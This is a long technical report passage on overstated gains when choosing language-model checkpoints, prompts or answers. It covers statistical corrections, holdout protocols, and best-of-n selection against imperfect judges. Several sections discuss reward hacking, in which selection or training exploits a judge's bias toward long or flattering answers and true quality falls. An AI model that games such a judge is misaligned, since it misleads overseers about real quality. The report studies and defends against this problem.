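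The bootstrap estimates the overstatement by repeating the selection on simulated data. In the version that *Winner’s curse in rare variant analysis* describes, researchers draw a random sample of the original participants and repeat the whole study on it. They then estimate each winning variant's effect again in the participants who were not drawn. The difference between the two estimates is an estimate of the overstatement.

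Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, devised a faster version that needs only the published estimates:

1. Treat each measured effect as if it were the true one, and add new random noise based on its standard error.
2. Rank the variants by their simulated z-scores.
3. At each rank, subtract the original z-score from the simulated one. This is the overstatement at that rank.
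4. Fit a smooth curve to these differences and use it to correct the original results.

The simulation can correct too little when candidates are nearly equal. If 16 candidates are equally good and their errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is 1.77 too high on average. The simulation treats the noise in the measured scores as real differences between candidates, so it estimates the overstatement at 1.25 on average and leaves about 0.5 uncorrected.

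### Replication samples

Bowden and Dudbridge note that the selected data alone cannot give an unbiased estimate of the top-ranked effect. The usual solution is to measure the effect again in people who took no part in the first study. The new estimate is unbiased whatever rule was used to select the variant, but discarding the first study wastes data. Simply averaging the two estimates would bring back some of the bias.

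Bowden and Dudbridge adapt a formula from clinical trials that corrects the average. For a single result $x$ that had to exceed a threshold $t$, followed by a replication result $y$, let $m$ be the usual average of $x$ and $y$, weighted by precision. With standard errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = m - \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\cdot\frac{\varphi(w)}{\Phi(w)}, \qquad w = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}{\sigma_1^2}\,(m-t)$$

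In the shipping example, the team measured a gain of 5 points over 50%, with a threshold of 3.9 points. Suppose it then compares 625 new pairs and measures a gain of 2 points. The average of the two gains is 3.5 points, but the formula gives 2.1, almost the same as the replication's result alone. If the two gains had been 10 and 8 points, the threshold would hardly have mattered, and the formula would give their average, 9.0.

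When several variants compete, the full formula replaces the threshold with the scores ranked just above and below each variant, so it also corrects for ranking. In simulations by Bowden and Dudbridge, it was always more precise than the replication alone, especially when the replication sample was much smaller than the original. A weighted estimator from Zhong and Prentice that uses both samples left some of the bias in place but usually had a smaller mean squared error than the unbiased formula.

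### How the methods compare on genetic data

Forde and colleagues compared the methods that work without a replication sample. In their main simulations, they generated 100 datasets of a million variants for each of eight settings. The settings differed in sample size (30,000 or 300,000 people), how strongly genes influenced the trait, and how many variants had an effect.

At the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the bootstrap reduced the root mean squared error of the reported effects by 15% on average, more than any other method. The FDR transformation and the better versions of Tweedie's formula performed similarly. Conditional likelihood often gave larger errors than no correction, especially in the larger samples, because it overcorrected effects just above the threshold.

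The winner's curse was also milder in the larger samples. More variants had effects that were easy to detect, so passing the threshold depended less on luck. Conditional likelihood removed bias best when luck mattered more, with 30,000 people and many variants of small effect.

Forde and colleagues then used real data from UK Biobank, a large health study. They split about 333,000 people into two halves, ran a separate study on each half and used one to check the other. For body mass index and height, the corrections changed the mean squared error as follows:

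| Method | Body mass index | Body mass index, halves swapped | Height | Height, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood (maximum) | +157% | +9% | +222% | +98% |
| Conditional likelihood (average) | +9% | −56% | +101% | +16% |
| Tweedie's formula | −45% | −61% | −23% | −29% |
| FDR transformation | −40% | −62% | −19% | −28% |
| Bootstrap | −49% | −61% | −22% | −28% |

The bootstrap had the best average improvement, at 40%, but the FDR transformation and this version of Tweedie's formula came within about three percentage points. Forde and colleagues conclude that none of the three has a clear advantage. At a looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, where luck has a larger effect, each reduced the error by about 65% to 70%, averaged over all the study's traits.

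For type 2 diabetes, by contrast, all the corrections made the estimates worse, and the bootstrap and the FDR transformation at least tripled the error. In one half of the data, 31 variants passed the strict threshold, but they represented only about two independent signals because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. Most of their effects happened to be larger in the other half. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals before relying on the bootstrap, the FDR transformation or Tweedie's formula.

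### What changes in preference optimization

No study seems to have tested this set of methods on judged gains from preference optimization. Whether they should work depends on how closely a project resembles a genetic study:

| Method | Main assumption | Verdict for preference optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional likelihood | One result with a known threshold | Suits "ship if significantly better", but unreliable near the threshold |
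| Tweedie's formula | Hundreds of comparable results with known noise | Suits large sets of runs or prompts, but not a few checkpoints |
| FDR transformation | Many results, mostly with little or no effect | Suits screening many small changes, but not comparing models that all improved |
| Bootstrap | Many independent results with known noise | Suits large sets of runs, but corrects too little when they are nearly equal |
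| Replication | New data that played no part in selection | Suits almost any project, but the new data need a trustworthy judge |

Most genetic studies use the same p-value threshold, so readers know the selection rule. A team that ships a model may have chosen its rule after looking at several win rates, and the conditional likelihood correction is sensitive to the rule. For example, one diabetes variant had an odds ratio of 1.33 in the original scan. The corrected ratio is 1.27 if the threshold was 2.25 × 10⁻⁵, but 1.09 if it was 5 × 10⁻⁷. The retest found 1.29. A team that wants to use this correction should write down its rule before testing.

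Conditional likelihood may suit a shipping decision better than the genetic comparison suggests, because it did worst in that comparison when most of the reported effects were easy to detect. A model with a true win rate of 52% would pass the team's test with 625 pairs only about 17% of the time, so luck plays a large part when it does pass. The estimate is also very uncertain for the same reason, so comparing a few hundred more pairs would be more useful than choosing between estimators.

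Tweedie's formula and the bootstrap need many comparable candidates. A training run may save 50 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints give similar answers, much as neighbouring variants carry similar information. A team might therefore have only two or three independent candidates, which would put it in the same position as the researchers with 31 diabetes variants. Checkpoints from separate training runs are more independent, although they still share some errors if the runs use the same judge and test prompts. A team that has the scores for each prompt can bootstrap the prompts instead of simulating separate errors for each checkpoint. This preserves the correlation across checkpoints in any errors that come from the choice of prompts.

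Best-of-n over many prompts produces enough scores for Tweedie's formula, since 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each give 16,000. But the formula also requires the standard error of each score. This is easy to calculate for a win rate over independent prompts, but for a single answer's score the team has to estimate it by scoring some answers repeatedly.

Geneticists also fix the list of variants before they see any results. In preference optimization, the scores from one round often determine the candidates in the next. This happens at every step of an online run, and also when a developer follows up a promising result with a similar experiment. Correcting only the final round does not remove any luck or judge error that earlier rounds built into its starting point.

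Genetics and alignment differ most in their measurement errors. All the corrections that use only the selected data assume that measurements scatter around the truth. This holds in a genetic study where the main error comes from chance in who took part, but persistent judge error breaks the assumption. In the running example, Tweedie's formula would therefore do no better than shrinkage based on repeat calls to the same judge.

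More data can make this problem harder to notice. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one but writes longer answers, and the judge overrates long answers enough to give the new model a 53% win rate. With 625 pairs, the expected z-score is 1.5, so the model will usually fail the test. With 10,000 pairs, the expected z-score is 6, and conditional likelihood barely changes such a result. Larger samples reduce the winner's curse in genetics, but here they make a gain caused by the judge's bias look well established.

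A replication on new prompts with the same judge would give about 53% again. The closest equivalent of an independent genetic study is therefore a comparison on new prompts by people, or by a holdout judge with different errors. If people do the replication, the team shouldn't use Bowden and Dudbridge's formula to combine the human result with the selecting judge's. The formula assumes that both samples measure the same effect, but the judge's result includes the bias that the replication is meant to remove. The team should base its estimate on the human comparisons and use the judge only to make that estimate more precise, as PPI++ does.

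## How to report gains after many rounds on the same judge and prompts

A new set of prompts can check a single choice, but most projects make many choices in a row and score them all on the same prompts. Suppose a team produces four new checkpoints in each of 20 rounds and keeps the best one if it beats the current checkpoint. If all 80 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the final checkpoint has the highest of 80 scores, which is on average about 2.4 standard deviations too high. A single round of four checkpoints would inflate the score by only 1.0 standard deviation on average.

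Luck builds up over rounds because the evaluation prompts stay the same. A checkpoint that happened to suit them in round 3 still suits them in round 10, and later checkpoints often inherit its lucky answers. If the team used new prompts in every round, a lucky checkpoint would lose that advantage the next time it was scored.

The same luck makes the current version harder to beat. If its score is 13 points too high, a candidate that is truly 5 points better but has average luck will look 8 points worse. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The effect is weaker when the candidate gives the same lucky answers as the current version, because the shared luck cancels out.

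The team can correct for luck in all the rounds at once by scoring only the starting and final versions on unused prompts. Each accepted change overstates its gain by exactly as much as it raises the current version's inflation, so the total overstatement over a project is the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

### Limiting what an evaluation set reveals

Reusing an evaluation set can inflate a score more than picking the best of many candidates. If 100 answer sheets for 1,000 yes-or-no questions are filled in at random, the best sheet will get about 54% right. But someone who sees all the scores can reverse every sheet that scored below 50% and take a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet will get about 60% right, although it would still get only 50% on new questions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on machine-learning competitions.

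One defence is the reusable holdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015). The analyst works freely with a training set but gets scores on a holdout set only through a filter. If the training and holdout scores are close, the filter returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The noise keeps any single example from influencing the answers much. The analyst can make very many queries as long as few reveal overfitting. However, the guarantee needs a large holdout, and a few hundred prompts would not be enough.

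Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, aims to keep only the best score so far accurate. The leaderboard changes only if a new model beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, and it then shows the new score rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the submitter learns only that the model wasn't a clear improvement. Small lucky improvements never reach the leaderboard, so nobody can build on them. A variant sets the step from the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores.

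Both methods assume that the scoring rule is correct and that the only problem is the limited number of examples. If a judge overrates long answers on every prompt, the training and holdout scores will agree, and the reusable holdout will confirm the inflated gain.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting an instruction

Hu and Tang also measured how much reuse inflated gains over whole runs of their instruction-rewriting experiment. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model saw four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of its instruction. The best-scoring version replaced the current one if it scored higher. The score was accuracy on a set of 16, 64 or 256 questions that stayed the same throughout a run. They measured real accuracy on the 600 held-out questions.

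The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down their design and hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. The mistakes they showed the model came from a separate pool, so the number of selection questions affected only the scoring. The averages over eight runs were:

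| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Final score too high by | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, but with 256 it was only 1 to 5 points too high. On Banking77, the score on the 16 selection questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell slightly. Using more questions also led to clearly better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K.

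Most of the inflation appeared early. With 16 questions, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in the last ten. This slowdown fits lock-in, as does a small exploratory test with three runs per condition. In that test, drawing new selection questions every round roughly doubled accepted rewrites, from 16 to 33, but the real gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 when the questions stayed the same. Most rewrites were harmful, and new questions gave each new batch another chance to be accepted by luck.

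Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model given a good starting instruction, had the same problem. With 16 questions, it appeared to gain 14.8 points on TREC, but its real accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With 256 questions, the apparent gain was 6.0 points and the real gain was 4.6. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a widely used program that improves prompts by analysing failures. With a strong starting prompt and 16 validation questions, GEPA appeared to gain 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

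Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not lead to better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. With 16 questions:

- Requiring a statistically significant improvement meant that almost nothing was accepted. On TREC, this lost 7.4 points of real gain for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.
- Choosing a rewrite on half the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points lower on average.
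- A Bayesian threshold based on a pilot study ended 2.1 points lower.

The last two differences were not statistically significant. The significance test did make the final score more accurate. For the smaller model on TREC, it was 5.9 points too high instead of 17.3. The Ladder probably involves a similar trade-off, since it also ignores small improvements.

A small audit gave a much more accurate estimate of the gain. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what the loop used with 16 selection questions. Across 151 runs, the gain measured on the selection questions was 10.8 points too high on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. The audit removed the bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points.

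An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. An audit of 16 questions had a typical error of 10.7 points, no better than shrinking the gain with the loop's own data. When the loop used 256 selection questions, its own score had a typical error of 4.7 points, smaller than the 6.7 points of a 64-question audit. An audit should therefore be large enough that its random error doesn't exceed the bias it removes.

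### From instructions to preference training

These loops changed a short instruction but not the model's weights. They also scored answers with fixed rules, so nearly all the inflation came from luck, and using more questions reduced it. In preference training, using more prompts reduces inflation from luck but not from the judge's persistent errors.

On a typical chat benchmark, luck may inflate the gain less than judge bias does. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would have a measured win rate about 3.3 points too high if the checkpoints' measurement errors were independent, and less if the checkpoints gave similar answers. In the report's opening example, the gain measured by the judge was 15 points too high.

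A model's weights can also absorb much more of a judge's error than an instruction of under 200 words can. In Hu and Tang's loops, the selection questions influenced the instruction only through which rewrites survived, whereas in preference training every verdict can change the model. Their figures are therefore a guide to the luck that comes from reuse, but the overstatement in preference training could be larger.

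An experiment by Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, did train the weights over several rounds. They ran three rounds of DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. The first round used an existing dataset of human preferences, and the later rounds used new answers from the current model, which a reward model had labelled. To add noise, they swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs. GPT-4.1-nano then compared the trained model with the starting model on 1,000 test prompts:

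| Labels swapped | Win rate, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The last column shows Fu and Xue's remedy. DPO normally measures each round's changes against the previous round's model. They instead used a weighted average of the models from all earlier rounds.

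Fu and Xue conclude that noise accumulates across rounds. The relevant rows are those with 10% and 30% of labels swapped, because at 50% the labels contain no information and at 70% most are wrong. In those rows, the win rate fell by about 2 points in round 3, which could be chance with 1,000 prompts. But on prompts from a different dataset, the win rate of the model trained with 10% of labels swapped fell from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

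Random swaps behave like per-call noise, which the trained model can't learn to exploit. The reward model that labelled the later pairs also scored the round-3 answers lower than the round-2 answers (0.589 versus 0.621 in the 10% case). If the trained model had been exploiting that judge, its score should have risen. The experiment is evidence that repeated training on noisy labels can make a model worse, but it doesn't measure how much a judge overstates the gain. It is also a reason to score every round, not just the last, although picking the best round is another selection step.

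### Correcting the winner's score by resampling prompts

Sometimes a team has no unused prompts left. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, propose a correction called RULER that needs only the scores the team already has. They designed it for public leaderboards, but its steps also apply to checkpoints:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts, with replacement. The sample is smaller than the full set of $N$ prompts, with a default size of $m = N^{0.9}$. For 500 prompts, this is 268. Keep all the models' scores on a prompt together.
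2. Rank the models by their average score on the sample.
3. Take the top-ranked model's score on the sample and subtract its score on the full set. Do the same at every other rank.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences at each rank and multiply by $\sqrt{m/N}$, since smaller samples are noisier.
5. Subtract the result from the reported score at that rank.

The smaller sample is needed because the ordinary bootstrap corrects too little when models are nearly equal. The extra noise in the smaller sample makes these models change rank more often, as truly tied models would. In simulations based on a coding benchmark, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before correction. The error fell to 0.21 points with RULER, 0.46 with the ordinary bootstrap, and 1.10 with a form of empirical Bayes shrinkage.

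Xu and colleagues also tested RULER on 14 real benchmarks. They ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored the leader on the other half. Correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. On the full benchmarks, the correction for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. It was only 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.1 points on WildBench, two chat benchmarks that use a language-model judge.

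A small correction can matter when the claimed improvements are also small. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, RULER lowered the leaders' score by 0.9 points. Seven of the record's 13 increases in 2025 were smaller than that.

RULER assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population and that the set of models is fixed. Its proof also assumes that the models fall into groups of exactly equal quality with clear gaps between groups. When one model is far ahead, RULER corrects too much. In an example where two models differ by 10 points, luck inflates the winner's score by 0.01 points, but RULER subtracts 0.18. The correction also depends on the exponent that sets the sample size. On AlpacaEval 2, the correction grows from 0.5 to 1.3 points when the exponent drops from 0.9 to 0.4, and the default exponent gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks.

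The assumption of a fixed set of models holds for the checkpoints of one planned training run, as long as the team includes every checkpoint it scored. It doesn't hold when each round starts from the previous winner, because earlier scores then determine which later candidates exist.

### Measuring the whole procedure after the search ends

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, avoid that problem by starting after the search has finished. Their method, SIREN, requires prompts that the search never used:

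1. Freeze a shortlist of candidates.
2. Score every candidate on the unused prompts.
3. Split these prompts into two halves. Use the scores on one half to give each candidate a weight, with higher weights for better scores. Then use the weights to average the candidates' scores on the other half.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.
5. For a confidence interval, give each prompt a random weight from a normal distribution and see how much the estimate changes over 2,000 repetitions. Each prompt counts both through the final scores and through its effect on the candidates' weights.

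The last step, called a multiplier bootstrap, includes the uncertainty from selection without repeating any training. SIREN assumes that the prompts are independent and that a small change in scores changes the weights only slightly. Picking a single winner violates the second assumption when two candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation of that case, intervals for a single winner contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the smooth weights.

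A drawback of SIREN is that it doesn't estimate the quality of the winner. It weights each candidate in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the candidate's accuracy as a fraction and $\tau$ is a setting that was 1 in the main experiments. With that setting, two candidates with accuracies of 40% and 30% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. This is close to choosing at random from the shortlist, whereas a team shipping a model would choose the candidate with 40% accuracy.

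Xu, Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's score on the evaluation prompts was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Part of that difference is real, because the best candidate is better than a weighted average of the whole shortlist. The researchers also picked a single winner on half the prompts and measured it on the other half, again averaging over many splits. The winner's original score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this estimate, and that gap is a better guide to how much was luck. A team that will ship one checkpoint should use the single-winner version or a much smaller $\tau$.

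RULER and SIREN both treat the judge's average score over an unlimited supply of similar prompts as the truth. They can therefore correct for errors that vary from prompt to prompt, including per-call noise and unusual scores for individual answers, but not for errors that persist on new prompts, such as the judge's bias toward length, flattery or confident mistakes. In the report's opening example, a correction the size of RULER's on AlpacaEval 2 would leave 14.5 of the 15 points of overstatement.

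### Comparing the gain with a model that did not change

A team can also measure how large a gain its evaluation would show if training had done nothing. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains*, a study of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They put an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained versions and looked at which mathematics problems it seemed to gain or lose.

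Xu and colleagues first asked for one answer per problem with the temperature set to zero, which should make the output repeatable. On 200 problems, the untrained model appeared to learn 6 and forget 9. Most of these changes came from the software processing many requests together. When they sent 64 requests at once, 16 verdicts changed between two runs, but only 4 changed when they sent one request at a time. When they instead estimated each problem's solve rate from 128 answers, only one apparent change remained.

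They also examined a popular measure of new abilities, the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves at least once after training. The model scored 28% without any training, because it solved 7 of 25 competition problems that it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. Each of the 7 had exactly one correct answer in the new set of 128, so requiring two correct answers would have reduced the score to zero in this comparison. But over 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter measure averaged 5.8%. One self-trained model scored 4.8%, no better than the untrained model's average.

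The 110 comparisons needed no extra experiments. Each training run began by evaluating the same untrained model, which gave 11 evaluations to compare in pairs. A team that has started several preference-training runs from the same model can reuse its starting evaluations the same way.

To apply this to preference training, a team could sample 20 new sets of answers from the starting model, treat each set as a checkpoint, and select the one with the highest win rate against the original answers. With 500 prompts, the winner would typically score 53% or 54%. A real checkpoint chosen from 20 candidates needs to score clearly higher than that. This test accounts for noise and selection, but not for the judge's bias toward habits that training creates, since the starting model doesn't have them. Xu and colleagues graded answers by matching them to known solutions, so that bias did not arise in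 their study.

### A protocol for choosing among checkpoints

The safest approach is to keep some prompts out of every decision until the team has chosen its final model:

1. Before training, divide the prompts into three sets, for training, selection and reporting. Put near-duplicates in the same set.
2. Write down which judge will select, who or what will measure the final gain, and how many prompts the report will use. People should supply at least some of the final judgments, since labels on the final model's answers can also calibrate a holdout judge.
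3. Make every choice with the selection set, including choices of checkpoint, learning rate and stopping point. Save the score of every candidate on every prompt, including rejected candidates.
4. Choose one model and freeze it.
5. Open the reporting set. Generate new answers from the starting model and the chosen model, show each pair in random order, and report the result with its margin of error, however disappointing it is.
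6. If the team then goes back to training, move those prompts into the selection set and reserve new ones for the next report.

The number of prompts depends on the gain that the team needs to measure. With one comparison per prompt and a win rate near 50%, the requirements are roughly:

| Size (percentage points) | Prompts for a 95% margin of error this small | Prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a gain this small |
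|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 400 | 800 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 9,600 | 19,600 |

The table covers only random error, not the judge's bias. If the team can afford 400 human comparisons, it can measure the gain to within about 5 points, which will often be more useful than a judge's estimate with a 1-point margin of error.

The selection set should get most of the remaining prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the difference between two checkpoints' win rates has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so the team can't reliably separate checkpoints that are closer than that. The team can use RULER's correction to plan a larger set, because inflation from luck falls with the square root of the number of prompts. If the correction is 1 point with 500 prompts, cutting it to half a point takes about 2,000.

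If a team opens the reporting set early to choose between two equally good finalists, the winner's win rate on 1,000 prompts is inflated by at most about 0.9 points on average. Choosing among ten raises that to 2.4 points. The team can accept a bias this small if it reports how many models it compared, but if it uses the scores to design the next round of training, it should no longer call the set a holdout.

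## How to decide how hard to select

Most of the corrections so far change the gain a team reports but not the model it ships. Correcting the report is enough while true quality is still rising. In the running example, going from 16 to 64 candidates raises the judged gain by 0.81 points and the true gain by 0.41. A corrected report would count only the 0.41, and the team could then decide whether that justifies four times as many samples.

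If true quality has begun to fall, correcting the report makes the estimate accurate but doesn't improve the answers. To improve them, the team has to select less hard, or select by something other than the judge's raw score. Shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't help, because the same answer still ranks first.

### Finding the peak

Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly except in the top 5% of its ranking, where it puts worthless ones. Quality rises steadily from 0 for the lowest-ranked answer to 1 at the 95th percentile, then drops to 0. The average quality of best-of-n is then $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.95^n$:

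| n | Win rate by the selecting judge | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.65 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.41 |
| 64 | 98% | 0.04 |

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe this pattern as a winner's curse and offer a method, HedgeTune, for finding the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is where the derivative of expected quality with respect to n is zero:

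$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

As before, $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at rank $u$, where 1 is the top. The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive only for answers ranked above $e^{-1/n}$, which is the 78th percentile when n is 4. Raising n moves probability from answers below that threshold to answers above it. At the peak, the gain from the good answers above the threshold exactly offsets the harm from the worthless ones.

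HedgeTune needs answers scored by both the selecting judge and a trusted source, either people or a stronger judge. Khalaf and colleagues treat this as a one-time calibration. The trusted scores can be simple, such as whether a person prefers each answer to a fixed baseline. With 16 answers to each of 100 prompts, a team would need 1,600 of these comparisons and could estimate true quality for every n up to 16. It shouldn't extrapolate to larger n, because Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of answers can rule out a decline in true quality there.

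HedgeTune can also tune two gentler versions of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson keeps the top answer but draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable. When scores are converted to ranks, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same judged gain, so it approximates ideal KL-penalized training with little compute.

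Khalaf and colleagues tested all three methods on small judges trained on a gold judge's labels, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, each method could be set to stop near the peak. The best setting was no selection when a judge's scores conflicted with the gold judge's throughout.

Drawing fewer candidates can work better than soft selection. In the example above, soft best-of-n reaches at most 0.62 even with a huge number of candidates, while best-of-4 reaches 0.65 with far less compute.

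True quality can turn more than once as selection gets stronger, although Khalaf and colleagues also state that it turns at most once, whatever the true reward looks like. Suppose answers are good only if the judge ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. True quality then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to about 0.05 near n = 50, and approaches 1 when n reaches several thousand. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker claim, that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than $Q(u)$ does. A team should therefore look at the whole curve, because a point where the derivative is zero could be a trough.

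### Why a large n is risky

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the harm an imperfect judge can do. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer by at most n, so if the judge's root-mean-square error on the starting model's answers is $\varepsilon$, its error on the chosen answers is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.2 for 16 candidates and 0.8 for 256. It describes a worst case, in which nearly all the error falls on the answers the judge ranks highest. With Gaussian errors, as in the running example, true quality never falls.

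If n is too small, the pool may not contain a good answer. Huang and colleagues measure this risk with coverage, which compares the starting model with a better target model. They divide each answer's probability under the target by its probability under the starting model, then average over the target's answers. A lower number is better. If the target produces only the best 1% of the starting model's answers, in the same proportions, the number is 100. Best-of-n then needs at least about 100 candidates to do about as well as the target, but at n = 100 the bound on judge error is already 0.5.

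Best-of-n has this conflict because n controls both how many answers the team searches and how much it trusts the judge. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method called InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Sample many answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $c$ at which the average of $\max\{(s-c)/\beta,\,0\}$ over all the answers is 1.
3. Use that quantity as each answer's weight, so that answers below the cutoff get zero.
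4. Go through the answers, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

If five answers score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, setting $\beta = 1$ gives a cutoff of 2.33, and the method picks the top three answers 53%, 33% and 13% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$ it always picks the highest, and with $\beta = 10$ it chooses almost at random. For a given $\beta$, no answer's probability can rise by more than a fixed factor, however many answers the team samples, so more sampling cannot increase exposure to the judge's errors without limit.

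On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Huang and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter judge to choose among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter judge, best-of-n gained 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism 12.4%. InferenceTimePessimism therefore avoided the loss with the weak judge and gained almost as much as best-of-n with the strong one. But Huang and colleagues used the best value of $\beta$ and did not look for the best n. With the weak judge, best-of-n improved accuracy at first and declined only later, so a smaller n would also have avoided the loss.

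Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n on theoretical grounds. They measure success by win rate instead of average quality, and measure the judge's error by how often it puts two typical answers in the wrong order. By those measures, no method can beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Best-of-n still performs worse when n is too large, so they propose a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as n grows. For a team that reports win rates, choosing n well probably matters more than replacing best-of-n.

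### Penalizing scores that may be wrong

Another approach is to lower the scores that seem least trustworthy and then select as usual. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of five judges: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance among the judges. In best-of-n with noisy training labels, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single judge. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent a decline with the last two methods. A single judge required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality.

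These methods work when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges score three answers, and the variance penalty is half the variance:

| Answer | True quality | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 5.2, 4.8, 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Strange | 2 | 12, 2, 2 | 5.3 | 2.0 | −5.8 |
| Padded | 3 | 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

One judge badly overrates the strange answer, so it ranks above the sound one by average score but below it by both cautious methods. All three judges overrate the padded answer by about 3 points, so they hardly disagree about it, and it ranks first by every method.

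Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward model ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles missed some faults because all the members made similar errors.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, look for unfamiliar answers instead of disagreement. They train a small network to predict the judge's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the judge's score. This can catch an odd answer even if every judge would overrate it. They tested it with up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training the network only on GSM8K:

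| Accuracy, at the best n → at n = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Judge with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

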